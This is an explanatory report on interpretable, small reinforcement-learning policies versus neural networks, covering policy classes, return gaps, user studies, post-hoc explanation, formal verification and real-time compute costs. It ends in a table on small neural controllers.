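# Small, explainable policies in reinforcement learning and what they give up against neural networks

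## What is a policy class, and what makes one small or explainable?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers (weights), and nobody can tell from the weights why the network outputs one action rather than another. Some researchers therefore restrict the policy to a form with a few dozen numbers at most, such as a weighted sum, a short decision tree, a formula, or a few lines of code. They expect such a policy to be easier to explain and check, to run fast enough for real-time hardware, and to need less training data. However,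 it may control worse than a network, or fail sooner when conditions change.

### The pendulum problem

One small test problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, part of a widely used open-source collection of simulated tasks, a rod turns about a fixed pivot and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there. The agent observes three numbers: the cosine and sine of the rod's angle θ, which is zero when the rod stands upright, and the angular velocity ω. Its action is a single number, a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. The reward at each step is

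−(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 torque²),

which is zero when the rod stands still and upright with no torque applied, and about −16.3 at worst. An episode starts from a random angle with a small random velocity and ends after 200 steps.

The torque limit prevents the agent from lifting the rod upright in one push. Raising the default rod (one kilogram, one metre) from hanging to upright takes 10 joules, but the maximum torque of 2 newton-metres supplies at most 2π, or about 6.3 joules, over half a turn. So the agent has to rock the rod back and forth, adding energy on each swing, and then brake it near the top.

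Formally, a task of this kind is a Markov decision process,

M = (S, A, p, r, ρ, γ),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, p(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) the reward, ρ the distribution of starting states, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds for the pendulum, because angle and velocity together fix how the rod will move under a given torque. The total reward in an episode is the return, and a policy π is as good as its expected return:

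J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where s₀ comes from ρ, the actions come from π, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. To give a sense of scale, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, measured an average undiscounted return of −149 for a large neural network on this pendulum. The worst conceivable return is about −3,255.

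Many training methods use two networks, called the actor and the critic in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future return to guide the actor's training. The critic is not needed after training, so only the actor counts towards the policy's size. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) takes advantage of this by pairing a large critic with a very small actor.

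### The main policy classes

A policy class is the set of policies a training method can choose from, such as all linear maps or all decision trees of depth 3. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines its task as finding the best policy in a fixed class, the programs that a restricted language can express compactly.

**Linear policies.** The action is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant:

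torque = w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ + w₃ ω + b.

A linear policy for the pendulum has four numbers, and the simulator cuts off any action beyond ±2. When the agent must pick from a short list of actions, a linear policy computes one weighted sum per action and takes the action with the largest sum. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints a linear policy with nine numbers for Mountain Car, a task with two observations and three actions.

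**Radial-basis policies** are also linear, but in fixed nonlinear features instead of the raw observations. Each feature is a bump around a chosen centre c in the space of observations, usually exp(−‖s − c‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 when the state s is near c and fades to 0 with distance. Training adjusts one weight per bump and a constant. The policy can then respond to velocity differently in different regions, which a plain linear policy cannot do.

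A **decision tree** is a branching sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a leaf, which holds the action. In an ordinary (axis-parallel) tree, each test compares one observation with a threshold, for example "is ω greater than 0?". A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves. Each test takes two numbers, one to pick the observation and one for the threshold, and each leaf takes one, so the pendulum tree has 7 × 2 + 8 = 22 numbers. In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted sum of all the observations with a threshold, which separates states more flexibly but is harder to picture. Leaves can also hold formulas instead of fixed actions. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts a small linear policy in each leaf and limits how many observations it may use. In the paper's printed lunar-landing policy,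 each leaf formula depends on one observation.

**Formulas.** A symbolic policy is a short closed-form expression. Cyranka and colleagues print several for the pendulum, and one of them simplifies to

torque = −(8.39 sin θ + 2.09 ω) cos θ + 0.24 sin θ.

With a little effort, a person can see why this policy works. Near the top, cos θ is close to 1, so the torque opposes both the lean and the motion. Below the horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the velocity term changes sign and pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving.

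**Programs.** A programmatic policy adds control flow, such as "if … else", to arithmetic. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) had a language model propose Python programs and kept those that scored best in simulation. Their best program for a similar pendulum, with torque rescaled to between −1 and 1, applies full torque in the direction of motion if the rod is more than 0.5 radians from upright, and −5θ − 0.9ω otherwise. An engineer who wants braking to start earlier knows which of the three constants to change.

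**Multilayer perceptrons.** An MLP passes the observations through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, max(0, x). Stable-Baselines3, a common library of training algorithms, defaults to two hidden layers of 64 neurons for some algorithms, such as PPO, and to layers of 400 and 300 for others, such as TD3. With three inputs and one output, a network with two hidden layers of 64 has (3 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 + 1) = 4,481 weights and constants.

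| Policy for the pendulum | Numbers in the policy |
|---|---|
| Program of Bosio and Mueller | 3 |
| Formula printed above | 3 |
| Linear | 4 |
| Radial-basis, 20 centres | 21 trained, 61 fixed |
| Tree, depth 3 | 22 |
| Oblique tree, depth 3 | 36 |
| Tree, depth 3, with full linear leaves | 46 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 51 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 64 | 4,481 |
| MLP, hidden layers of 400 and 300 | 122,201 |

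Counting only the constants slightly understates the size of the formula and the program, because it leaves out which operations they apply to which observations.

### Few numbers do not guarantee a readable policy

An MLP with ten hidden neurons has 51 numbers, hardly more than a depth-3 tree with linear leaves, but it is much harder to read. Work by Orfanos and Lelis helps explain why. For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either active (its weighted sum is positive and passes through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once we know which neurons are active, the rest of the calculation is linear. In their example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, only the third neuron is active at the input (0.5, −0.5), so the network reduces to 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5. At another input a different set of neurons may be active, in which case a different linear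 rule applies.

From this they prove that a ReLU network with a single output is exactly equivalent to an oblique decision tree with linear leaves, where each test checks whether one neuron is active. Ten hidden neurons give ten tests on every path and up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Most of those leaves are unreachable for the pendulum, because ten planes can cut a three-dimensional space into at most 176 regions. But up to 176 linear rules is still a lot to keep in mind, and because they are all built from the same 51 numbers, changing one weight can alter many of them.

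In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) used an existing tool to copy the optimal policy for a three-dimensional navigation task exactly into a tree, which had 68 tests. A person can find the action for one state by following a single path from top to leaf, but has to read all 68 tests to know what the policy does in general. Kohler and colleagues distinguish these as two senses of simulatability, the ease of working out one action by hand and the ease of reading the whole policy. They note that a compact MLP can be easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree. The 68 tests were also unnecessary in this case, since Vos and Verwer found a tree with seven that performed equally well.

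Whether a policy is explainable therefore depends on the particular policy and how it is used. Its class and parameter count give some indication, but they are not enough to decide.

### Interpretable policies and explanations added afterwards

In this report, a policy is interpretable if a person can follow the computation that produces its actions. The alternative is to let a neural network choose the actions and explain them afterwards with a second method. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls the first approach intrinsic and the second post-hoc. One post-hoc method, SHAP, estimates how much each observation contributed to a given action. Others select a few revealing episodes to show the user.

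Paleja and colleagues object that explanations of the second kind are not guaranteed to be accurate, or to apply beyond states close to the one they explain. For the pendulum, an attribution might assign most of the current torque to angular velocity, but it would not show that the effect of velocity reverses as the rod passes the horizontal. The formula above shows this directly. The objection seems fair when the purpose is to check or certify a controller, but it matters less for a user who only wants to know what led to one decision.

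A simple model trained to imitate a network can either replace the network as the policy or only explain it. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy from the start and 34 that build a readable substitute for an opaque one, most often a decision tree. If the tree chooses the actions, it is an interpretable policy, and learning it from a network doesn't make it any harder to read. If the network still chooses the actions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it misleads wherever the two disagree.

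### Two ways to lose return

Suppose a small policy earns less than the best possible policy. Either no policy in its class could have done better, or a better one exists and training missed it. The total loss splits exactly into these two parts:

representation gap = J(best policy) − J(best in class)

training gap = J(best in class) − J(policy found)

Neither can be negative. The pendulum supplies an example of each.

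A linear policy has a single weight on angular velocity. If the weight is negative, the velocity term brakes the rod everywhere, so the policy cannot build up the energy to lift it from rest at the bottom. If the weight is positive, the policy keeps driving the rod at the top and cannot settle it there. No choice of the policy's four numbers can both swing the rod up and balance it, so linear policies have a representation gap on this task that more training cannot close.

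Short formulas compare better with the large network. Cyranka and colleagues tested one from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) that averaged −150 in the standard simulator, almost the same as the network's −149. Their own formula, discussed above, averaged −165. A second formula with the same structure but different constants, which they tuned by another method, averaged −207. Returns vary so much with the starting position that the difference between −165 and −207 is uncertain, but any real difference must come from training because the two formulas share a structure. The effect of training is much clearer in the formula they fitted to the network's actions without tuning it for reward, which averaged −1,061.

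In most control tasks nobody knows J(best in class), so the two gaps cannot be measured separately. Vos and Verwer computed it for some small problems with a finite list of states, by posing the search for the best tree as an optimisation problem whose solution a solver can prove optimal. They rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 1. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid without falling into holes, the best tree of depth 3 scores 0.96. A tree of the same depth trained with VIPER, a method that trains trees to imitate a stronger policy, scores 0.67. The representation gap is 0.04 and the training gap 0.29. In an artificial task built on the exclusive-or function, the best tree scores 1.00 and the VIPER tree 0.34, so the whole loss is a training gap, though someone who saw only the VIPER trees would probably have attributed it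 to the limits of small trees. The solver completed its proofs for 7 of 13 problems within two hours. It needs a full description of the problem with a finite list of states, which a continuous task like the pendulum does not have.

Adding policies to a class can only shrink the representation gap or leave it unchanged, but the training gap may grow because training has more policies to search. For example, a modest ReLU network can compute any linear policy. If a linear policy gets more reward than such a network on some task, the network's training failed to find a policy at least as good as the linear one, even though its class contains one.

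This affects how to read nearly every comparison in the field. The best policy of all is usually unknown, so researchers compare a small policy with a trained MLP, and the MLP has gaps of its own. What they measure is

J(MLP found) − J(small policy found) = (both gaps of the small policy) − (both gaps of the MLP).

The result can be close to zero because the small class is adequate for the task, or because the network was badly trained. It can also be negative.

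## Why do people want a controller they can read?

A readable policy is worth a loss of return only if someone uses what they learn from reading it. Researchers describe five uses: predicting what the controller will do, finding its faults before deployment, correcting it by hand, deciding who is responsible when it causes harm, and proving that it never takes a particular action. A reader can predict one action by tracing the policy once, but has to understand the whole policy to find its faults. Proofs rely more on computation than on a person reading the policy.

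### Who needs it, and for what

Being able to predict a controller's actions matters most to people who work beside the machine. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained policies for drones that track wildfires, and argue that a firefighter working with such a drone should be able to see its policy. Doctors already use readable rules under time pressure. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of torso injuries, limits every rule to fewer than ten logical steps so that a clinician can apply it in real time.

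Developers want to find faults before deployment. Their standard example is a medical prediction model rather than a controller. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The correlation was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. Researchers noticed the problem because a rule-learning program trained on the same records had produced the rule in readable form.

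In Silva and colleagues' work on wildfire drones, the best tree compares distances to the north and west and moves the drone in those directions, never south or east. This works in the simulator, where every fire spreads from southeast to northwest, and the paper presents the rule as a sensible reflection of that. But a firefighter reading the tree would see that the drone cannot turn back if the wind changes. The return doesn't measure this weakness, because no simulated fire spreads the other way.

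Once someone has found a fault, a readable policy may let them repair it without retraining. Paleja and colleagues suggest editing the thresholds of their lunar-landing tree directly. Process control engineers have long worked this way, retuning a few constants when a valve or a pump changes. Readability also matters when the operator knows something that the controller cannot observe, such as that a sensor is drifting. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, describes the same difficulty in American courts. The COMPAS risk score does not account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for it themselves, but they cannot tell how much to adjust the score because they cannot see how it was calculated.

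Questions of responsibility involve people who may never have used the system. For driving, Paleja and colleagues list insurers and the police alongside developers and passengers. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that precedents on negligence and liability start to fail when a hospital gives a model's recommendation the same standing as a human instruction. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that disclosure alone is not enough, because people can challenge a decision only if they can question the reasoning behind it. A readable policy lets an investigator establish which rule made a car brake late, but nobody wrote that rule, so the investigator still has to ask who chose the reward and who approved the result.

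Proof matters most where a single wrong action can injure someone, as in driving and robotics. Paleja and colleagues give the example of a guarantee that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when its sensors detect a person within five metres.

### Nine numbers, worked by hand

The linear policy that Kohler and colleagues print for Mountain Car is small enough to try most of this on. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth like the pendulum. The agent observes the position x, from −1.2 to 0.6, and the velocity v, from −0.07 to 0.07. The floor of the valley is near −0.52 and the goal is at 0.5. At each step the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the largest:

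left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

| Position | Velocity | Left | Coast | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | right |
| −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | left |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0.187 | −0.548 | 0.359 | right |
| 0.3 | +0.02 | 0.249 | −0.240 | −0.010 | left |

Near the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is how a weak engine builds up speed. Each row takes six multiplications. A reader can work out the whole policy by subtracting one score from another. "Right" scores higher than "left" when v > 0.0133 + 0.0443x, and higher than "coast" when v < 0.0476 − 0.0389x. These two lines describe nearly everything the policy does. It pushes left below the first, coasts above the second and pushes right in between. The lines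 cross at x = 0.41, and beyond that the policy never pushes right.

The lines also show a fault. At zero velocity the policy pushes right everywhere to the left of x = −0.30. In the simulator, a push to the right adds 0.001 to the velocity at each step, and gravity subtracts 0.0025 cos 3x. The two cancel where cos 3x = 0.4, at x = −0.386, so a car at rest there stays there. Episodes start at rest between −0.6 and −0.4. A car that starts at −0.4 climbs slowly to about −0.37, slides back and repeats, never moving fast enough to make the policy switch to "left". This happens in every episode that starts between −0.42 and −0.40, or one episode in ten.

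The last row of the table shows another fault. The car is climbing towards the goal and would reach it in 11 steps if pushed steadily to the right, but the policy pushes left and turns it round.

Ordinary testing would have revealed that the car gets stuck, but not why. It could easily have missed the other fault, which appears only if the car reaches that place at that speed. Both faults disappear if the policy ignores position and pushes right when v is zero or positive and left otherwise. The engine then adds energy whenever the car moves. Kohler and colleagues print this policy to show how they write policies as code, so its faults don't reflect on their better ones. The nine numbers specify what the policy does, but the reader also needed the equations of motion to see that it was wrong.

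### What counts as readable

Lipton calls a model simulatable, the strictest sense of transparent, if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. The person should be able to take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation "in reasonable time". Lipton also distinguishes two senses of simulatability, the ease of working out one action and the ease of reading the whole policy, noting that the size of a decision tree can grow much faster than the path a single input takes through it.

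The same two policies can rank in opposite orders under the two senses. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, but any one action takes only ten comparisons. The pendulum network with ten hidden neurons needs 40 multiplications for one action but has only 51 numbers in all. Someone who has to predict the next action will prefer the tree, but it is not obviously better for someone who has to audit the whole policy. This is why Lipton objects that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. Kohler and colleagues measure the two senses by the time a policy takes to compute an action and the size of its code.

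Lipton does not say how much is "reasonable", but remarks that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. Rudin cites an old psychological estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. By that standard, a tree of depth 3, with its seven tests, is about the largest policy a reader can hold in mind.

Lipton also separates simulatability from decomposability, which requires every part of a model to have a meaning of its own. Linear policies meet this requirement less well than their reputation suggests. In the Mountain Car policy, the velocity weight is +8.2 in the score for "right" and +22.6 in the score for "coast", so at high speed the car coasts, even though the +8.2 alone looks like a reason to push right when moving right. Adding the same amount to all three velocity weights would leave every action unchanged,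 because only the differences between the scores matter. Lipton similarly warns that in a linear predictor of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

### What happens when people try

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for Cart Pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policies were a decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a simplified network. Participants predicted each policy's action in five states. They rated the tree and the list as more interpretable and usable than the network, and worked through them faster (p < 0.0001 for every comparison). The paper does not report how many predictions were right.

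To make the network in this study easier for participants to follow, the researchers reduced its weights to binary values and left out the activation functions. Without activation functions, layers of neurons are equivalent to one weighted sum per action. The participants therefore compared a tree with a linear policy drawn as a network, and preferred the tree. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

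Paleja and colleagues measured how accurately 34 participants, with an average age of 25, could calculate a driving policy's acceleration and lane change on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway. Participants did this in three situations each for a tree with formulas in its leaves, the same tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network (an MLP). They got more answers right with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a picture of the traffic did not make the policies seem more interpretable, and practice did not help. Participants were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, and the researchers suggest that they tired or that the first questions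 were easier.

A policy that an engineer can read may not be readable to a passenger or a patient. In a study with 231 online participants, *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that trees helped people predict an agent's actions better than text did, and that people rated programs as the hardest form to use. But participants with little computing experience predicted better from a modified text than from a tree or a program.

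There is less evidence on linear policies. Kohler and colleagues cite several earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than oblique trees, linear models and networks, but those studies tested classifiers rather than policies. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people inferred the actions of a tree that plays the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. The study included no other kind of model, so its results can't be used to compare trees with linear policies or networks.

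These experiments support the fairly narrow claim that people can work out a single action faster, and probably more accurately, from a small tree than from a network. This is the sense of simulatability that depends on how much work each action takes. Participants did not have to describe a whole policy or find a state in which it goes wrong. The argument for the use that developers care about most still relies on examples.

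### Explaining the network instead

Post-hoc explanations are meant to meet some of these needs without replacing the network, but Rudin rejects them for high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical treatment. An explanation that matched the network on every input could replace it, so any explanation that still needs the network must be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which those are.

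Even an explanation that matched all of a model's outputs could be wrong, because it might reach them from different inputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that uses race might reproduce the predictions well. Defendants who relied on that explanation would wrongly believe that the model had judged them by their race.

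Occasional disagreement between an explanation and the network is a bigger problem in control, because a controller acts many times in a row. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network it explains on 1% of steps, at random. Over a pendulum episode of 200 steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is 87%. Most of these disagreements will be harmless, but a different action leads to a different next state, and from there the tree may describe a trajectory the network would never have followed.

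Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about equally well on data from one Florida county. This example is weakened by COMPAS's documentation, which Rudin notes suggests a readable formula that the company keeps secret. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms that Rudin's group tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. All of these models make predictions from tables of data and don't take actions that change their later inputs, so they are weak evidence about controllers.

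Philosophers have answered the charge that explanations "must be wrong". Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists have never required their models to be strictly true. Physicists assume frictionless planes and learn from them. Sullivan sees the task as distinguishing such idealisations from explanations that deceive. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, compares explanations of a machine's decision with the way people explain actions by their intentions. Zerilli argues that an explanation with roughly that form is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, if it also lets people track how the system behaves. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues on practical grounds that approximate explanations can improve the joint accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

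One of Rudin's examples supports the defenders of post-hoc explanations. A network that read X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on the image, and Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. An explanation that is wrong in places can still raise a suspicion, which an engineer can then test on the network itself.

The defence works for understanding and some fault-finding, but not for correction or proof. If an engineer edits a threshold in an explanatory tree, the network's behaviour does not change, and a guarantee about the tree need not hold for the network wherever the two disagree. Correction and proof require the readable policy itself to be in control. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what is left to do if explanations turn out not to work and readable models do not scale up. That question is pressing for large general-purpose models,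 but less so for a controller with a handful of inputs, where a readable policy is at least a realistic candidate.

### Proving what a controller never does

In formal verification, a computer program checks the controller instead of a human reader. The engineer picks a set of forbidden actions and a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for each observation. The program then checks whether any state in the box leads to a forbidden action. In the example of Kohler and colleagues, a lunar lander is close to the ground and the forbidden action is thrust towards the ground. If the program finds a state that leads to a forbidden action, the engineer can study it as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has covered infinitely many states, which no number of simulated episodes can do.

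For a linear policy, the check is short enough to do by hand. Suppose we want to confirm that the policy always pushes right when the car in Mountain Car is stuck, with position x between −0.40 and −0.37 and velocity v between −0.002 and 0.002. The score for "right" exceeds the score for "left" by −1.732x + 39.067v − 0.521. A weighted sum is always smallest at a corner of this box of states, and the signs of the weights determine which corner. Here it is x = −0.37 and v = −0.002, where "right" leads by 0.042. "Right" also leads "coast" by at least 0.86 throughout the box, so the policy pushes right in every state in it.

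A decision tree can be checked in the same way. Every test compares one observation with a threshold, which cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so each leaf has its own box. In the procedure Paleja and colleagues describe, the program goes through the tree once, records the box of every leaf, and looks up the actions of the leaves whose boxes overlap the box being checked. If a leaf holds a formula instead of a fixed action, the corner rule gives its range. The work grows in proportion to the number of tests times the number of observations. In an oblique tree the regions have slanted sides, so each leaf requires solving one small optimisation problem (a linear program).

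Orfanos and Lelis proved that a ReLU network is equivalent to an oblique tree, so the same method works in principle, but the number of leaves can make it impractical. If 30 neurons can each be either active or inactive within the box, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, each with its own linear rule.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines whether there is a shortcut for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In its results, "polynomial" means that some method stays manageable as the model grows. For the problems marked "complete", nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The column for trees covers a slightly wider class, free binary decision diagrams.

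| Question about a model | Trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these known inputs settle the output, whatever the rest are? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Would some set of at most k of this case's inputs settle it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many completions give "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

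The second row is the closest to verification, and there, as in the first row, both trees and linear models are easier to analyse than the network. In the last two rows, finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is hard for trees and easy for linear models, while counting is easy for trees and hard for linear models, so the theory doesn't show that either class is more interpretable. Kohler and colleagues say the paper shows that the time needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters, but this is stronger than what Barceló and colleagues prove. Known exact methods do take exponential time in the worst case, but proving that every method must would prove more than P ≠ NP, which is itself still an open problem.

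The worst case also depends on the number of inputs, so networks are easier to check in low-dimensional control. One hidden layer of 64 neurons with three inputs divides the input space into at most 43,745 regions, which a computer can check one by one. With 24 inputs, the same layer could produce more than 10¹⁷. Network verifiers avoid most of this enumeration by first bounding what each neuron can do within the box, then splitting the problem into cases only where the bounds don't settle the answer. Since 2017, a common test for verifiers has been a family of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Current verifiers can resolve most of the standard queries about these networks. The usual pendulum network has only 128 hidden neurons, so the need to check its individual actions is no longer a strong reason to replace it with a tree.

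Kohler and colleagues tested networks with at most two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They ran 500 random queries per task through a network verifier and found that proof time rose steeply with network size even in that range. They did not compare proof times for trees and networks, because the two need different software and the comparison would partly measure the software.

Trees can lose their advantage depending on how the engineer poses the question. A box usually contains states that never occur, such as a lander resting on both legs at full speed, and a counterexample among those is useless. One remedy is to train a network to recognise realistic states and search only among them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that this makes questions about a tree as hard to answer as questions about a network, because the query now includes a network. Writing physical limits as simple inequalities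 avoids the problem.

All these queries concern single actions, but safety usually depends on their consequences. We proved that the Mountain Car policy always pushes right in a certain box. To prove that the car never leaves the box, we would have to follow every state in it through the equations of motion, step by step. After each step the possible states may spread over several leaves, and we would have to follow each leaf separately. A tree with eight leaves allows up to 8¹⁰ sequences of leaves in ten steps, again about a billion. A small policy makes each step easier to check, but the number of sequences can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

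## Does real-time control need a small policy?

A physical pendulum keeps falling while the policy computes an action, whereas a simulator pauses. A controller that runs at 50 Hz has a control period of 20 ms, in which it must read the sensors, compute an action and send it to the motors. Real-time control means meeting that deadline in every period. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) gives the tolerable delay from sensor to motor as about 100 ms for a self-driving car, a few milliseconds for the inner loop of a robot arm or quadrotor, and 100 microseconds (µs) for a fusion reactor.

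In real-time control, the slowest computation matters more than the average one. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm. It starts with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the machine to search for the best sequence of future actions, applies the first action, and searches again at the next step. A search took 114 ms on average and 733 ms at worst, so the controller could reliably take only 1.4 actions per second, compared with almost nine if every search took the average time.

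Engineers also care about jitter, the variation in computing time from one step to the next, because they usually design controllers to act at regular intervals. Memory and energy matter on small robots, which run on microcontrollers (cheap chips that combine a slow processor with a little memory). *TinyMPC* (Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on the 27-gram Crazyflie drone, which has 192 kB of working memory, 1 MB of flash storage and a processor that draws about 0.15 watts.

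### Counting the operations

A neural network's computation is mostly multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. For a quadrotor with 12 observations and four rotor thrusts, a linear policy needs 12 × 4 = 48 multiply-adds per action. An MLP with two hidden layers of 32 neurons (32×32 for short) needs 12 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,536. A decision tree of depth 5 needs none, since it makes five comparisons and looks up the four thrusts in a leaf.

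Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, timed small networks on a microcontroller running at 128 MHz (128 million cycles per second). Their networks use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, where others use ReLU. Estimating 10 cycles per multiply-add, 250 per tanh and about 1,000 for everything else reproduces their quadrotor times to within 5%. The table below uses the same estimates but leaves out the 1,000 cycles (8 µs) for everything else. It allows 20 cycles for each comparison in the tree and four bytes for each stored number.

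| Quadrotor policy | Multiply-adds | Estimated time | Share of 20 ms | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 5 | 0 | 0.8 µs | under 0.01% | 0.8 kB |
| Linear | 48 | 4 µs | 0.02% | 0.2 kB |
| MLP, 32×32 | 1,536 | 245 µs | 1.2% | 6.4 kB |
| MLP, 64×64 | 5,120 | 650 µs | 3.3% | 21 kB |
| MLP, 512×512 | 270,336 | 23 ms | 116% | 1,085 kB |

The tree is about 300 times faster than the 32×32 network, but both finish long before the deadline. Only the 512×512 network is too slow, and it would not fit in the Crazyflie's flash storage either. Practitioners do use networks of that size, since larger networks are often easier to train.

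These estimates depend on the chip and the code. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units takes 93.4 µs on a drone's flight controller. That is about 30 nanoseconds per multiply-add, compared with 78 under the rule above. At that speed, the 512×512 network would take about 8 ms. The whole control loop takes 137.6 µs, so about 44 µs goes to other work that a smaller policy would not shorten.

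A readable policy can also be slower than a small network. Computing an exponential probably takes about as long as computing a tanh. If so, the radial-basis policy with 20 centres for the pendulum would take about 45 µs on the 128 MHz chip. An 8×8 tanh network for Cartpole, which has one more observation than the pendulum, takes 39.5 µs.

### Networks with 2 to 32 neurons per layer

Cao and colleagues tested how small a network could be and still control a robot safely. They trained networks with two hidden layers of equal size (2×2, 4×4, 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32) on two tasks. In Cartpole, the policy observes four quantities and must balance the pole and bring the cart to a commanded position. In the quadrotor task, it observes twelve quantities and directly sets the thrust of each rotor to reach a commanded point and hover there. They ran each task at 50 Hz and at 100 Hz, and added noise to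 the sensors and motors.

They trained the networks with evolution strategies, which make random changes to all the weights and move towards the changes that score best. They then tested each trained policy on randomly drawn starting states and noise. If it broke a safety limit, such as the cart moving more than 0.35 metres from the centre, or scored below its promised minimum return, they added the failed case to the training set and trained again. If it passed, they enlarged the region of starting states and repeated the process.

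A pass means, with 99% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 1% of such cases. In principle, 459 random trials without a failure are enough, because a policy that failed 1% of the time would pass them all with probability 0.99⁴⁵⁹, just under 1%. This guarantee is weaker than a proof that covers every state in a box, but it applies to whole episodes rather than single actions.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks of the same sizes using soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, with penalties for breaking the safety limits. They also tried both methods in a residual form, in which the network only adds a correction to a fixed linear controller. The table shows how many of the five sizes passed.

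| Task | Deep RL | Deep RL, residual | Evolution | Evolution, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 50 Hz | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cartpole, 100 Hz | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

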